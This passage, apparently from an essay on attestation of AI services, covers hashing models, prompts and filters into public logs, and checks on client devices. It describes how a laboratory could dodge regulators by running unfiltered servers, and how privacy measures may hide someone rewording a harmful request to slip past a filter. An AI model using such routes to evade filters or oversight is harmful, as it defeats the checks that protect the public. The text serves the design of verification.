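2. The laboratory enters the same hash in a public log, with the hashes of the system prompt and the filter.
3. A server that answers the hospital's questions attests to all three.
4. The hospital's software compares them with the log and with the tester's report.

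If the laboratory retrains the model, the first hash changes and the old test no longer counts; if it weakens the filter, the third hash changes. How much work it takes to approve new versions depends on how often each part changes. Meta releases new operating system images about once a week but updates its models irregularly, and the models' log entries stay valid for months. A regulator could therefore test models a few times a year and leave routine updates to another reviewer. Someone would still have to examine those updates, because a new system could let requests bypass the filter even if the filter itself hadn't changed.

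The hospital learns only about the server that handles its requests, which is all it needs, but a regulator wants to know about every server. A laboratory with 1,000 servers could attest to the filter on 900 of them and sell unfiltered answers from the other 100. When the check protects users' privacy, each user has a reason to reject a server that fails it. But a customer who wants help with a cyberattack would prefer a server without the filter and won't report it. The regulator would therefore need an account of all the laboratory's chips, as it would for attested training reports.

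Privacy can also weaken a safeguard. Meta designed its service to hide even the amount of traffic to the models that classify requests, so that Meta cannot infer the results. A filter in such a system can still block a request for instructions to make a poison. But if the laboratory can neither read requests nor link them to a person, it may not notice that someone has tried fifty wordings of the same question. To detect this, the protected software would have to keep some record of users, and users would have to be able to see from the published code what is recorded and who can see it.

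### Servers that check the phone

The companies also check the user's device. Meta's service issues credentials so that it can accept requests only from "authentic WhatsApp clients". Google describes the attestation between phone and server as mutual, and Apple's phones attach a single-use credential to each request. Running large models is expensive, so the companies have a legitimate reason to keep out programs that would flood their servers.

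These AI services check a user's device without identifying the user to the server that reads her request. At Google, one server authenticates the device and counts its requests, then gives it an anonymous token to show to another server. Camenisch had proposed much the same separation for the TPM in 2004. But anonymity doesn't help someone whose device or program fails the check, as users of independent Android systems have found with banking apps.

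Client attestation also affects who can check the company. A user who distrusts Meta might write a program that checks the server's attestation more strictly than WhatsApp does. Meta's servers would probably reject the program because it was not an authentic client, and she would then have to rely on Meta's app to check the server.
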